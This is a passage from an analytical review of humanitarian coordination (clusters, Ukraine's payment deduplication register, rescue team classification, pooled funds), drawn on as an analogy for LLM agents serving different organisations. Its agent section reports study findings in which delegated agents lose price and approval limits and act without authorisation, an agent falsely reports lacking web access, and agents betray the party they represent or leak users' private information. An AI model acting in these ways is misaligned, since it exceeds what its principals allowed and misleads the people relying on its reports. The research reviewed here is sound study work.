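Some conflict is unavoidable, as when two agents each make a valid request for the last free slot. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) points out that if software grants requests in the order it receives them, that order can change who gets access even when the agents' intentions stay the same. Rejecting every conflicting request removes the advantage of being first but can also prevent useful work. Whoever writes the rule is in effect choosing between the agents' principals. Tests have yet to show how often agents create conflicts that they could have avoided by talking.

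The forecast about neglected tasks would be wrong if agents looked beyond their instructions, noticed what was missing and asked who was responsible for it.

The best-known catalogue of failures in agent teams is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of agent runs from seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines the three groups these fall into: faults of system design, such as an agent departing from its role; misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another has told it; and failures of verification, in which agents check results badly or not at all.

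The failure rates from 2025 are a poor guide to today's much stronger models, but the categories are still useful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to newer agents that diagnose faults, and attributed 32.3% of failures to misalignment between agents. Proceeding on an assumption instead of asking for clarification accounted for 6.8%, and withholding information for 0.8%.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an early version of the MAST study, by Cemri and colleagues, tried giving agents clearer roles and organising their work differently, but this was not enough. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the researchers concluded that better models would not be enough either, because an organisation of capable people can still fail if its structure is flawed. In the teams they studied, one developer could rewrite every role. Nobody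 can do that when agents belong to different organisations, so poorly fitting roles should be harder to correct.

### One order, two meanings

Agents can also conflict because they understand the same instruction differently. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented order that a buyer's agent sends to a supplier's agent. The order lists coffee, a quantity of 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Each has processed the order correctly by its own organisation's conventions, so neither reports an error.

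A fixed message format would not catch this, because every field contains a permitted value. For example, 132 of the 365 dates in an ordinary year (36%) become a different valid date if the reader swaps the day and the month. Software that expects the month first could reject 25-07, and 07-07 means the same in either order, but software can't detect an error in 03-07 unless the organisations have agreed on the order.

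Relief agencies have also understood the same word differently. Sida and Schenkenberg report that some agencies in Bangladesh thought "protection" should guide the whole response, while others mainly took it to mean precautions built into their services. The joint plan of March 2018 made protection central, and agencies could agree to that while expecting to do quite different things. An AI agent that receives only the completed form has less chance of noticing such a difference than a person, who may hear a colleague say something odd in a meeting.

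### Agents that serve different principals

Very few experiments involve agents that serve different principals. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, and only two were mainly about coordination between agents of any kind.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test so far. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 simulated scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent had its own principal, private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by message. A directory listed the other agents and what they could do. The models were recent and included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

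In the legal scenarios, a lead agent had to produce a document using records that other agents held. Shekkizhar and colleagues varied whether the instructions said which agent had the missing records. The lead usually asked for the records when it was told who had them, but otherwise it often contacted nobody. In one antitrust case, the lead's report listed an expert's report and a sales file as "not provided", although the lead had never contacted the agents that held them.

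This supports the forecast about neglected tasks, but imperfectly, because the task did have an owner. The lead agent was responsible for the whole document and failed to look for what it needed. A task in no agent's instructions should be even easier to miss, though these legal scenarios did not test that.

In other scenarios, the agents had conflicting instructions. In the security cases, one agent had a private memo with instructions to keep a particular name out of its account, while another had the only evidence pointing to that name. If both did what their principals wanted, their accounts would contradict each other. Across the study, agents sometimes filed records that should have matched but didn't. Agents that succeeded compared the wording line by line before filing.

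When one agent passed part of its job to another, price ceilings and approval requirements often disappeared or changed, and the second agent then did things nobody had authorised. The NGOs that overreached after the tsunami had chosen to take on the extra work, whereas these agents exceeded their authority because a limit had been lost.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. One agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages another way. When agents accept a mistaken report like this, they stop trying. Assigning several agents that could do the same job therefore provides little protection unless something prompts them to check one another.

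These results show that such failures happen with current kinds of agents, but not how common they would be in real use. Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the scenarios to diagnose problems rather than measure their frequency, and don't claim that their list of 20 failure types is complete.

The forecast also assumes that agents follow their principals correctly, which they don't always do. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on 75 conversations in which an agent acted for one party while dealing with another whose interests might differ. The models split sharply in how loyal they stayed to the party they represented. A prompt with seven ranked rules kept the rate of harm at or below 20% for nine of the models. Some conflicts between organisations' agents may therefore come from an agent giving away its own side's position.

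An agent with several principals has a different problem, like that of the coordinator in Cox's Bazar, who had three reporting lines. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models did not keep stable priorities when their users' objectives conflicted, and violated users' privacy more often as conversations went on.

There is less evidence about an agent that coordinates others while competing with them. The nearest commercial equivalent is a marketplace that sets the rules for its sellers' agents and also runs its own agents. Reid and colleagues treat the marketplace's agents as ordinary participants, so they leave out the advantage those agents have because their owner writes the rules.

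## Did coordinating bodies and lead agencies improve relief?

The cluster reform of 2005 was meant to settle, before the next disaster, who would lead each sector. It therefore tests whether a forum and a leader can get independent organisations to work together when no one is in command.

### Two early evaluations

Two evaluations judged that the clusters did slightly more good than harm. When the Inter-Agency Standing Committee accepted the clusters in 2005, it asked for an outside evaluation after two years. For *Cluster Approach Evaluation*, Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues (2007) visited Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and Uganda, consulted over 400 people and received 334 replies to an online survey. They wrote that the clusters had "begun, slowly, to add value". For *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report*, Steets, Grünewald and colleagues (2010) also visited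 Chad, Congo and Uganda, and added Haiti, Myanmar and the occupied Palestinian territory. They wrote that the clusters' benefits "slightly outweigh" their costs and shortcomings.

The clearest improvement was that clusters in long-running crises got better at working out which services were missing and who could provide them. Lead agencies also persuaded some partners to move. By 2010, coverage had improved in several neglected fields, including child protection, nutrition and help for survivors of sexual violence, and duplication had fallen. Leadership also became more predictable, so newly arrived NGOs knew whom to contact, and lead agencies had assigned more and better-trained staff to coordination.

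But nobody could hold a lead agency accountable for its performance. Stoddard and colleagues found no case in which the UN's Humanitarian Coordinator in a country had got a poorly performing lead agency to give up its role. Most people they consulted saw little practical use in the rule that a lead agency must fill a gap itself as a last resort, because large gaps stayed open anyway.

Local organisations gained little. By 2007 they had seen no significant increase in participation or funding. By 2010 the clusters had in several cases weakened local capacity, partly because agencies had set them up without first examining what already existed. In 2023 national NGOs still held only 5% of leadership roles despite making up 45% of cluster members, while UN bodies held 54% of the roles and made up 7% of members, according to OCHA's *Cluster coordination at national level*.

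The clusters also added work, especially where they duplicated existing forums. After some sudden disasters, agencies opened as many as 11 clusters without considering whether each was necessary, which made it harder to set priorities. In 2010 many clusters still focused on process, and many local coordinators had too little time for the job.

Steets and colleagues put the clusters' financial cost at less than 1% of humanitarian aid. Global appeals for the clusters came to 0.74%, and coordination within a country came to about 0.6% in two of their cases, so the full cost may have been slightly higher. If the clusters used 1% of aid, they would have paid for themselves by making the other 99% only about 1% more useful. But these figures seem to cover only money raised for coordination, not the time people spent in meetings.

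Neither evaluation can show how much of the improvement came from the clusters, because other reforms, including new pooled funds, happened at the same time. The 2007 team found that planning improved most where such a fund backed the clusters. The 2010 team described its evidence as largely qualitative, so its finding about duplication is a judgement rather than a count.

### Ten field hospitals in Léogâne

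Léogâne, the city closest to the epicentre of Haiti's 2010 earthquake, shows how a cluster could reduce duplication with very few resources. The earthquake had damaged or destroyed at least 80% of the city's buildings. About ten field hospitals were working there, and more NGOs kept arriving. OCHA opened an office there 12 days after the earthquake. Stephanie Julmy, who worked for OCHA in Léogâne during the first two months, describes what followed in Humanitarian Practice Network's *Coordinating the earthquake response*.

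OCHA and the provincial authorities set up clusters for health, food and shelter, and OCHA chaired them until the lead agencies' staff arrived. The field hospitals had too many patients and too few specialists. At the health meetings, the hospitals arranged to refer patients to one another and exchanged equipment and specialists, which Julmy compares to a market.

Referrals can raise a patient's chance of treatment without adding doctors. Suppose each of ten hospitals independently has a 30% chance of having the right specialist free. A patient who can try only one hospital has a 30% chance of treatment. If that hospital can refer the patient to any of the others, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. The gain in Léogâne was probably much smaller, because all the hospitals were overwhelmed at once.

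OCHA also needed to know where people had gone, but few agencies had time to find out, so it borrowed assessment experts from a European Union civil protection team. They toured the area with district representatives and located informal camps, and OCHA then directed agencies to particular places and groups. The official joint assessment wasn't ready until six weeks after the earthquake, and it was too general to use. It didn't distinguish the three badly hit sections of Léogâne from the ten that had suffered much less.

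The arrangement had serious weaknesses. Lead agencies sent dedicated staff late, and the NGOs that stood in for them could do so only briefly, so the leadership of some clusters kept changing. Agencies delivered most of their aid to camps and neglected people living in front of their damaged homes. They also gave more to Léogâne than to neighbouring Gressier. People sensibly moved in response, and the number of camps rose in Léogâne and fell in Gressier. Agencies didn't properly discuss fair distribution until people had begun to move. A cluster can evidently keep its members from interfering with one another and still leave a neighbouring area short of aid.

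Julmy was describing her own office's work and gives no count of the duplication it prevented. The hospital referrals are more convincing than her general praise for the clusters, because it is clear how the referrals would have helped.

### How much coordination is enough?

The hospitals in Léogâne helped one another without merging their work. Knox Clarke and Campbell (2015), in *Exploring Coordination in Humanitarian Clusters*, describe three levels of coordination between complete independence and full merger. Agencies that drill wells can illustrate them:

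- **Communication** means that organisations share information and each uses it as it likes. One agency tells the others where it plans to drill.
- **Alignment** means that organisations keep their own plans but adjust them to fit what others are doing. A second agency hears about the well and drills in another village.
- **Collaboration** means that organisations agree on shared objectives and priorities and give up some freedom to act alone. The agencies decide together where the whole district needs wells, and divide up the drilling.

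Knox Clarke and Campbell reviewed the literature and surveyed or interviewed hundreds of cluster members and coordinators. They found that clusters overwhelmingly worked by alignment, even when their work looked like collaboration. Members usually wrote a "joint strategy" by planning their own projects first and then combining the plans into one document. Joint assessments gave everyone an overview of needs, but agencies seldom used them to design programmes.

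Most members found alignment worth the time and independence they gave up for it. Collaboration usually wasn't worth it, except in a few cases such as joint advocacy. But this finding reflects what suits the members, who may want less coordination than survivors need. Steets and colleagues point out that donors and agencies carry the burden of coordination, while affected people suffer when it is missing. An agency that gains nothing from a week of joint planning will reasonably stay away, even if its presence would have got a clinic to a village that has none. Voluntary coordination may not be able to sustain much more than alignment, even if more would be better for the people who need help.

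Knox Clarke and Campbell expected smaller clusters to work better but found no evidence that they did, possibly because large clusters form subgroups. They also found that group decisions were better than individual ones and no slower. Clusters worked better when the coordinator was independent of the lead agency, and when the lead agency kept its own programmes and its role as a funder separate from the cluster. National NGOs were still largely left out, partly because of complex language, expensive technology and their own lack of time.

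### A widely used model that few people have tested

A strong test of the clusters would compare similar crises with and without them and measure what happened to the people affected, but researchers have done very little of this. Lotfi, Bou-Karroum and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinating the Provision of Health Services in Humanitarian Crises*, report that their group's systematic review found only four studies of whether coordination works. All four provided very low-quality evidence, so the true effect could be very different from the one reported. Only one tested a formally defined model, the cluster approach. The studies suggested that coordinated management may improve access to care and the resources available to health services.

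Lotfi and colleagues also looked for descriptions of coordination models. They screened 14,309 records and found 34 suitable papers describing five models. Clusters were the most widely reported model, appearing in 16 of the 24 case studies, but hardly anyone had measured their effect.

Later evaluations are broader but have similar limits. WHO's *Formative evaluation of the Global Health Cluster* covers 2014 to 2025 and uses a design that WHO describes as non-experimental. WFP (2026) synthesized 65 of its own evaluations and concluded that joint assessments and shared tools had reduced duplication. However, these evaluations were about WFP, and its own evaluation office wrote the synthesis. Even if dozens of case studies find the same result, they can't show what would have happened without a cluster.

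A trial that withheld coordination from half of a disaster zone would be hard to run, so the weak evidence doesn't mean that the clusters failed. Two evaluations three years apart reached similar conclusions, and the Léogâne hospitals show one way a forum can help. It is reasonable to think that clusters reduced duplication and helped agencies find gaps, but nobody knows by how much, or how many lives they saved.

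### The humanitarian reset

The clusters are now changing faster than anyone can evaluate them. In late 2024 Tom Fletcher, the head of UN relief, requested a report on reducing bureaucracy, and in January 2025 the United States suspended its humanitarian funding. A reform called the humanitarian reset grew out of both, according to ICVA, a network of NGOs. By 2025 global humanitarian funding had fallen 30% from its 2022 peak, to $33 billion. Eight UN agencies, eight international NGOs and the International Committee of the Red Cross announced a total of more than 31,000 job losses that year, according to *Humanitarian Year in Review* (2025).

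Chaiban and Waaijman argued for reform because the clusters had become too heavy, bureaucratic and UN-centric. Their plan combined clusters that shared partners, skills or government contacts. They decided against merging health with nutrition, or shelter with water and sanitation, because the organisations involved have different expertise.

Many of the mergers have now happened. In February 2026 the International Organization for Migration and the international Red Cross federation began jointly leading a new cluster for shelter, land and displacement sites (IFRC 2026). WFP's clusters for logistics and emergency telecommunications have also merged. Other clusters are closing. The Global Protection Cluster lists Cameroon, Colombia and Nigeria as countries where its clusters are being phased out.

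In Afghanistan, the Humanitarian Coordinator began a review in November 2024, before the funding crisis. OCHA's *Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan Afghanistan 2026* reports that, as a result, agencies merged several specialised groups into the shelter and protection clusters. They also began replacing two overlapping sets of regional bodies with teams that include organisations working on longer-term basic needs. They kept provincial teams for sudden emergencies.

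Chaiban and Waaijman predicted that fewer layers and meetings would lower costs and speed up decisions, but they said the full implications weren't yet clear and recommended a later analysis of costs and savings. An earlier reform had similar aims. In December 2011 the heads of the Standing Committee's organisations agreed to make clusters leaner and limited in time, according to Food Security Cluster's *The Transformative Agenda and the Refocused Clusters*. Yet more than a decade later, in 2023, only 16% of clusters had a plan for handing over their work.

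The cuts to staff may matter more than the new structure. In mid-2025, the clusters' global coordinators projected that only 36% of coordinator posts would be staffed full-time by the end of the year, the lowest share since systematic tracking began in 2018. They projected 25% for the posts that manage a cluster's information. OCHA's *The Pulse of Coordination 2024* gives the 2024 share for coordinators as 64% in one place and 69% in another. OCHA warns that the cluster approach could become hollow.

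Many of the remaining coordinators also have another job, often in the lead agency's own programme. Knox Clarke and Campbell found that clusters worked better when the coordinator was independent, so these second jobs may do more harm than the lost hours alone would. Local coordination was weak even before the cuts. In 2024 dedicated coordinators filled only 25% of the capacity needed below the national level, and 61% of the coordinators there had a second role. OCHA reports that the number of local clusters fell from 1,153 to 930 that year. Late and overstretched staff had caused many of the problems in Léogâne, so cutting local coordination staff is a risky way to save money.

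Critics also say the reset distorts information about needs. To match the money available, planners focused on the people with the most severe needs. Lilly and Pearson (2026), in *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why*, argue that many other people are disappearing from the plans. The reported number of people in need fell from 339 million in 2023 to 239 million in 2026, although displacement and hunger had worsened. New methods of calculation explain part of the fall. Lilly and Pearson blame the rest on political pressure and a narrower definition of need, and say that trust in the process is "evaporating".

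If they are right, the reset is undermining the clusters' ability to find gaps, which seemed to be their main strength. Agencies with too little money have to leave some people without help, but removing those people from the count also makes it harder for anyone else to see that they need it. However, this argument comes from two critics of the process, and concentrating on severe needs may still save more lives than spreading the money thinly.

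The mergers will be difficult to judge on their own merits because they took place while agencies were losing staff and money. A merged cluster with half its former staff could do badly even if merging was a good idea.

### Coordination by area, and by local organisations

One alternative is an area-based forum, which brings together everyone working in a district, whatever their sector. In Léogâne, for example, agencies couldn't put up shelters until somebody cleared the rubble, but that job didn't clearly belong to any one cluster. A district forum could treat the two jobs as one problem. It also gives local organisations a better chance to lead, since they know the district and don't need an office in the capital.

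OCHA tried a version of this in Colombia, Niger, the Philippines, South Sudan and later Somalia. Affected communities were meant to set the priorities, supported by flexible funding. According to OCHA's *Flagship Initiative evaluation launch and roundtable outcome note* (2026), the people reached overwhelmingly preferred this approach to ordinary aid distributions. But it remained small and did little to change the wider system. People's preferences are important evidence about aid, though they don't show whether the approach reduced duplication or cost less.

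Coordination after clusters close has had mixed results. ICVA's *Coordination in Transition* (2025) compares Indonesia with Iraq. Indonesia activated clusters in 2006 and gradually moved to national leadership, with steady support while UN agencies and international NGOs handed over to local organizations. Iraq's new area-based bodies struggled because their terms of reference kept changing and they aimed to do more than their resources allowed. Indonesia has frequent disasters and a strong national government, so its success may be hard to copy in a country at war.

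In wars, local organisations sometimes lead because the UN can't reach the area or needs permission to enter it. *Adapting Humanitarian Coordination* (Smith, 2024) studied Syria, Nigeria, Sudan and Myanmar through 41 interviews and other research. Smith, a former director of an NGO forum, concludes that coordination led by NGOs or communities can adapt faster than the UN's system, but that it needs direct funding, experienced leaders and shared services such as transport. Smith adds that international agencies mustn't simply pass the danger on to local staff.

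Area-based coordination also replaces the gaps that clusters can leave between sectors with gaps between areas, where people can be missed. Aid drew people from Gressier to Léogâne because nobody was balancing aid between the two communes. A district forum would need some link to neighbouring districts, and specialists in health or water would still need a way to keep standards consistent across a country.

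Local leadership depends on who controls the money as well as on the type of forum. D+C reports that NGOs, especially local ones, have had few opportunities to shape the reset. In ICVA and InterAction's *OCHA US Reserve Allocation Member Survey* (2026), which covered the $2 billion that the United States gave through OCHA, NGOs listed setbacks for local organisations among the main problems. The survey received 104 responses from 72 organisations, so it shows that some NGOs have this complaint but not how widely they share it.

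### Leading without authority

Lead agencies influenced organisations they couldn't command. The 2007 evaluation found that they redirected partners towards gaps in relief, and by 2010 members had begun to hold one another to account, even though they had very little accountability to the Humanitarian Coordinator. OCHA could guide agencies in Léogâne because it knew where the camps were and they didn't. These agencies wanted to help, so telling them where the camps were was enough to change where they went.

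Agencies are also more willing to follow a leader that has a clear role and provides useful services. WFP's synthesis found that the agency's leadership was strongest in the clusters it formally led, such as logistics, where other agencies need its transport. When its role was unclear, the agency sometimes took charge without enough consultation and strained relations with its partners. Competition for funds also discouraged UN agencies from working together.

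A lead agency has more power over other agencies when it also distributes their funding. By 2007 international NGOs were already receiving a growing share of their funds through lead agencies. Steets and colleagues warned that members who depend on this money may find it harder to remain neutral, particularly if the lead agency has close ties to peacekeepers or to a party in the conflict. This is one reason to keep a lead agency's funding role separate from its cluster work, despite the loss of influence.

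The reset gives Humanitarian Coordinators more say over how coordination is structured. *Empowering Humanitarian Leadership* (2025) proposes that they and their country teams choose which coordination bodies a crisis needs, with a sliding scale of international involvement. Chaiban and Waaijman want cluster coordinators to report partly to the Humanitarian Coordinator. Neither proposal would let a Humanitarian Coordinator order an independent NGO to move its clinic.

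A leader without authority has the most trouble when a task costs more than any member wants to pay. The last-resort rule was meant to solve this, but it gave lead agencies a responsibility without the money to meet it. For AI agents with different principals, this suggests that a coordinating agent could steer others away from work already under way by telling them about it. It would have much less success getting an agent to take on a costly task that its own principal had no reason to fund.

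## Did shared records, entry standards and pooled resources improve relief?

Agencies can coordinate in some ways without a leader and with hardly any discussion. An agency can check a shared list before it pays a family, or fly its staff on another agency's plane, without accepting anyone else's strategy. These mechanisms require less of an agency than a cluster does, and unusually detailed figures are available for one of them.

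### Checking payment lists in Ukraine

By July 2022, 28 organisations were giving cash to people affected by the war in Ukraine and reporting to the Cash Working Group, the forum that coordinates cash aid. *Registration, Targeting and Deduplication* (Tonea and Palacios, 2022) is based on interviews with 33 people who worked on this aid. Two of them estimated that about 20% of registrations were duplicates. Because agencies had different criteria, an honest family might have to apply to several before one accepted it.

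The Estonian Refugee Council built a tool for finding overlaps within days of the invasion. In May 2022, on the Cash Working Group's recommendation, agencies began using Building Blocks, a shared register supplied by WFP, according to Ukraine Cash Working Group's *Ukraine CWG Data Management* (2025). The check has four steps:

1. A new member loads its records of the households it has already paid.
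2. Before each round of payments, it uploads a list of the households it intends to pay and the amounts.
3. The software compares this list with the other members' records and flags possible overlaps.
4. The agency removes the overlapping payments, and only then confirms the rest with its bank or payment company.

An agency has its own reason to do this, because each payment it drops leaves money for another family in its programme. The register was free, and agencies could keep their own databases. Agencies with American funding had another reason to join, because the US aid agency's inspectors treated duplicated assistance as an improper payment.

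Membership grew from 18 organisations in August 2022 to 52 by December 2023, and 63 were enrolled in overlap checks by mid-2025. Some agencies were reluctant at first. Some had tried to get their own systems adopted instead, and others thought the choice of Building Blocks had been opaque. European privacy law made some international NGOs wary of UN systems. The register runs on a blockchain, a ledger that several organisations can hold in identical copies, and several agencies didn't understand it. In principle the members own and run the register together, but in Ukraine there was no time to arrange that, so WFP ran it for them.

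### How much did the register save?

Between May and August 2022, the 18 organisations checked UAH 10.5 billion (US$337 million) of planned payments and removed UAH 1.2 billion (US$35 million), or 11.7%, according to WFP's *Building Blocks Ukraine Unintended Assistance Overlap Prevention Report* (2022). The removals affected 78,623 households, about 7% of those on the lists, so the average amount removed per affected household was larger than the average amount planned per household. This may be because large families were more likely to apply to several agencies, or because some families were on three or more lists.

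WFP got this figure by adding up the payments that agencies had removed. It first went through 1.7 million records row by row and asked each organisation to review its own. Some had uploaded the same file twice, which created false overlaps, and others had entered one month's payment instead of three. Even after these corrections, the household counts don't quite match. WFP's totals imply that 85,420 households were on a list but received nothing, which is more than the number that had a payment removed.

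WFP then divided the savings by UAH 6,660, the recommended amount for one person for three months, and concluded that agencies could make about 185,000 additional transfers. WFP's *People at the centre of humanitarian response* reports this figure as the number of additional people who received support, but the calculation doesn't show whether agencies spent the savings on more transfers.

Later estimates cover longer periods.

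| Period | Estimated saving | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May to August 2022 | US$35 million | WFP |
| First 18 months | US$100 million | *Rapid Reflection on Cash Coordination for the Ukraine Response* |
| April 2022 to December 2023 | US$170 million | WFP staff |
| To the end of 2024 | US$207 million | Ukraine Cash Working Group |

The two middle figures are hard to reconcile. WFP staff estimated the continuing savings at about US$500,000 a week, so three more months would account for less than US$7 million of the US$70 million difference.

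None of these estimates has a comparison group. Without the register, agencies might have prevented some of the same overlaps by dividing up districts, so its true effect may have been smaller. But the register came too late to prevent overlaps in the UAH 5.6 billion that the 18 organisations had paid out before they began using it, about a third of all the aid in their records. Even with a wide margin of error, this evidence is much firmer than the evidence for the clusters, because each saving is a payment that an agency had planned and then dropped.

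### When the check is wrong

Dropping a duplicate payment saves money only if the household receives the other one. Some of Tonea and Palacios's interviewees said that households stayed in the system for months without receiving a first transfer. If a second agency saw such a household on the register, it might drop that household, leaving it with neither payment. If this happened with 2% of the payments removed by August 2022, agencies would have wrongly stopped about 3,700 three-month transfers.

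Agencies also had not agreed on what counted as a duplicate. A family that had received a single emergency payment might still need monthly support, but a simple check would treat the two as duplicates.

The register also missed real overlaps. Family members in Ukraine have their own tax numbers, but agencies checked only the head of each household, so a husband and wife could each register as head with different agencies. Tonea and Palacios recommended checking every adult, comparing only programmes with the same amounts and duration, and setting a common deadline for uploading lists. They also recommended a procedure for people who say a recorded payment never arrived.

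To protect privacy, the register stores anonymous identifiers instead of names, birth dates or biometric data. This would limit the harm from a leak, but the check works only if a person has the same identifier in every agency's records, so anyone who matched an identifier to a person could link those records. In 2022 agencies were also discussing whether to connect the register to a government system. Some displaced people may have avoided registering with the government because they feared conscription, and a connection could have exposed them to the authorities.

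A list of payments can't show who was missed either, because people who never register don't appear on it. Agencies relied heavily on online registration, yet about 59% of adults in rural Ukraine had few or no digital skills.

### Maps of who is doing what

Agencies use activity maps to look for gaps in aid. These maps are often called 4Ws because they record who is doing what, where and when. Lotfi and colleagues describe an early version for organisations giving mental health support to Iraqi refugees in Jordan. Each organisation filled in spreadsheets about itself and its work, choosing from 11 types of activity. Coordinators ran the exercise three times and adjusted the form after each round. The results showed which areas had the most and fewest activities, but not whether any organisation moved as a result.

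The Jordan map tracked activities in 30-day cycles. Such a map goes out of date faster when projects are short. If projects end at random and last 90 days on average, the chance that a 30-day-old entry is still correct is e^(−30/90), or 72%. The chance is 92% if projects last a year on average and 37% if they last 30 days. The map would also lack every project started since the last update. It would therefore be least reliable in the first weeks of a disaster, when short missions come and go and agencies most need to know where others are.

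Reporting to a shared map also benefits other agencies more than the one that reports, which may be one reason so few NGOs in Aceh reported to the reconstruction agency. In Ukraine, WFP's evaluators found that two large charities, World Central Kitchen and Global Empowerment Mission, were giving out food across the country but at first didn't routinely coordinate with the food cluster. A map based only on the cluster's members would have shown gaps where these charities were already feeding people. They later began reporting every month.

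Agencies also need to compare the map of activities with a map of needs. The food cluster's partners worked in 122 districts in the first half of 2024, but the cluster had figures on people in need for fewer than half of those districts. Even good data may not reach the people who want it. *Rapid Reflection on Cash Coordination for the Ukraine Response* reports that some members of the Cash Working Group complained that there were no figures by province when the group already had them.

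Maps of planned work are more useful than maps of past work because agencies can still change their plans. For the winter of 2024–25, agencies in Ukraine told coordinators which settlements they intended to help. This meant coordinators could spot likely overlaps early and ask the agencies to compare their lists, according to Shelter Cluster's *Winterization 2024-2025 Lessons Learned* (2025).

### Classifying teams before they arrive

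An entry standard is meant to stop incapable responders from adding to everyone else's work. After the 2004 tsunami, the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition suggested that some form of certification might help governments decide whom to work with. The influx of unprepared medical teams into Haiti in 2010 strengthened the case for certification. The foreword to de Ville de Goyet and colleagues' study described a WHO plan to register foreign medical teams and field hospitals as a welcome first step towards accreditation.

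Writing standards does not ensure that agencies meet them. NGOs and the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement began the Sphere Project in 1997, after the Rwandan genocide, to set minimum standards for relief. But an agency can endorse Sphere without anyone testing whether it meets the standards.

Search-and-rescue teams do have a test, run through the International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG). Governments and rescue organisations formed the group in 1991, with the UN as its secretariat, after foreign teams had rushed to Armenia following its 1988 earthquake with little coordination. Since 2005 teams have been able to volunteer to be classified. Experts from other countries examine a team's records and equipment and watch it work through a long simulated building collapse. A medium team must be able to work around the clock at one site for seven days, and a heavy team at two sites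 for ten days. Teams have to repeat the test every five years.

When a team lands, it reports to a reception centre at the airport. A coordination cell working with the national authorities then assigns it a sector of the disaster zone. The cell already knows from the team's classification what the team can do, which saves the time needed to investigate. Classification also makes teams less likely to choose sites blindly, provided they go where the cell sends them.

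WHO published a similar scheme for medical teams in 2013. Type 1 teams treat outpatients, type 2 teams can also perform surgery and admit patients, and type 3 teams provide more complex hospital care. Teams are supposed to bring what they need so they don't use up local supplies. A health ministry that knows each team's type can send a surgical team to a town that has lost its operating theatre, instead of finding out after a team arrives that it can only run a clinic.

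The April 2015 earthquake in Nepal was a major early test of the medical scheme. Coordinators could sort the foreign medical teams by type, but so many flights converged on Kathmandu that its single-runway airport became a bottleneck. Many of the rescue teams had never been classified. Türkiye asked for international help on the day of the February 2023 earthquakes, and thousands of foreign rescuers arrived from dozens of countries. Medical teams again deployed through WHO's scheme. Classification helped the authorities sort these teams quickly, but it couldn't provide landing slots, or vehicles to carry rescuers across a disaster zone covering several provinces.

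The number of people rescued is a poor measure of whether classification works, because survival depends heavily on how soon rescuers arrive, as it did in Haiti. Fairer measures would be how long teams waited for an assignment and how often they searched the same site. Classification is also voluntary, so it keeps unprepared teams out only if the host government turns them away. That is hard to do when people are trapped and another country is offering help.

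Entry standards can also exclude capable organisations that lack the resources to show they are capable. This has happened with relief funds, which require applicants to pass financial and management checks. ICVA's *Risk Sharing in Pooled Funds* (2025) found that complex risk checks too often keep smaller organisations from receiving money directly, so a disproportionate share goes to international NGOs and large national ones.

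### Putting money in one pot

OCHA runs pooled funds for particular countries. In each country, the Humanitarian Coordinator decides what the fund should pay for, with advice from a board of donors, UN agencies and NGOs. Agencies then submit proposals, and a committee ranks them. To get money, an agency must propose work that fits the coordinator's priorities, so the fund can influence organisations even though nobody has authority over them.

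For most of their history, these pooled funds have been too small to influence much. They typically provide 3% to 6% of humanitarian spending in a crisis, according to InterAction's *U.N. Humanitarian Funding Mechanisms* (2026). In 2024 they allocated US$938 million to 1,103 projects. The UN's internal auditors (OIOS) judged the funds' management effective overall in their *Audit of the management and oversight of country-based pooled funds* (2025). Running costs were moderate, at about 3% for managing each fund and another 3% for UN support, before the agencies' own overheads.

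Open competition takes time, so coordinators can instead invite selected agencies to apply. This route is meant mainly for sudden emergencies, but it accounted for 58% of the money in 2023 and 56% in 2024. In ten of the 15 such allocations that OIOS examined, coordinators invited only one agency per project, and in five of those ten they had not recorded why. Skipping the competition makes it harder for other agencies to trust that the choice was fair.

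Another delay arises when a UN agency passes money on to an NGO. CERF (2012), a paper on the UN's global emergency fund, treats the speed of this transfer as one factor in whether projects are timely. WFP (2015) found that pooled funds were valuable to WFP's own operations largely because they were relatively timely. The two are compatible because WFP receives money directly from the funds, while an NGO working for a UN agency has to wait for that agency to pass it on.

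OCHA is also slow to close the funds' projects. It is supposed to do so within 270 days of completion, but by November 2025 it had not closed 35% of those launched between 2016 and 2023. This didn't necessarily delay any aid, although some agencies still owed refunds that the funds could have spent elsewhere. Only 12% of projects between 2022 and 2024 ran for more than a year, so the funds may do little to relieve the insecurity that Cooley and Ron blame for secrecy among NGOs.

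The $2 billion that the United States pledged in late 2025 made the pooled funds far more important. An American official said OCHA would "control the spigot" (Fortune, 2025). The package targeted 18 crises and tripled the pooled money available in those countries, according to *UN welcomes $1.8 billion US boost for humanitarian operations* (Mishra, 2026). The head of UN relief said in May 2026 that the money had helped reach 14.4 million people in four months and that agencies were allocating money faster. By then, $1.71 billion of the pledge was in use. These are OCHA's own figures, and they don't show how many people the same money would have reached if the United States had paid each agency directly.

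Local organisations seem to have lost funding. National NGOs' share of the country funds, including money passed on by other agencies, rose from 36% in 2022 to 46% in 2024, but the amount fell from $439 million to $426 million because the funds were shrinking. *Cash-strapped UN agencies receive lion’s share of humanitarian pooled funds* (Usher, 2026) reports that after the American contribution, direct funding to local and national NGOs "plummeted" while the UN agencies' share rose sharply. A single fund makes it easier to follow one plan, but a decision about who is eligible affects everyone at once.

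### Sharing planes, warehouses and convoys

Common services are the easiest of these mechanisms to join. If ten agencies each need to move two people, one 20-seat plane can replace ten charter flights and use one landing slot instead of ten. That matters when a damaged airport is the bottleneck, as in Port-au-Prince. But agencies lose flexibility. With one flight a week, someone who could need to travel on any day waits three and a half days on average, and longer if the plane is full, so an agency with money and an urgent job may still charter its own plane.

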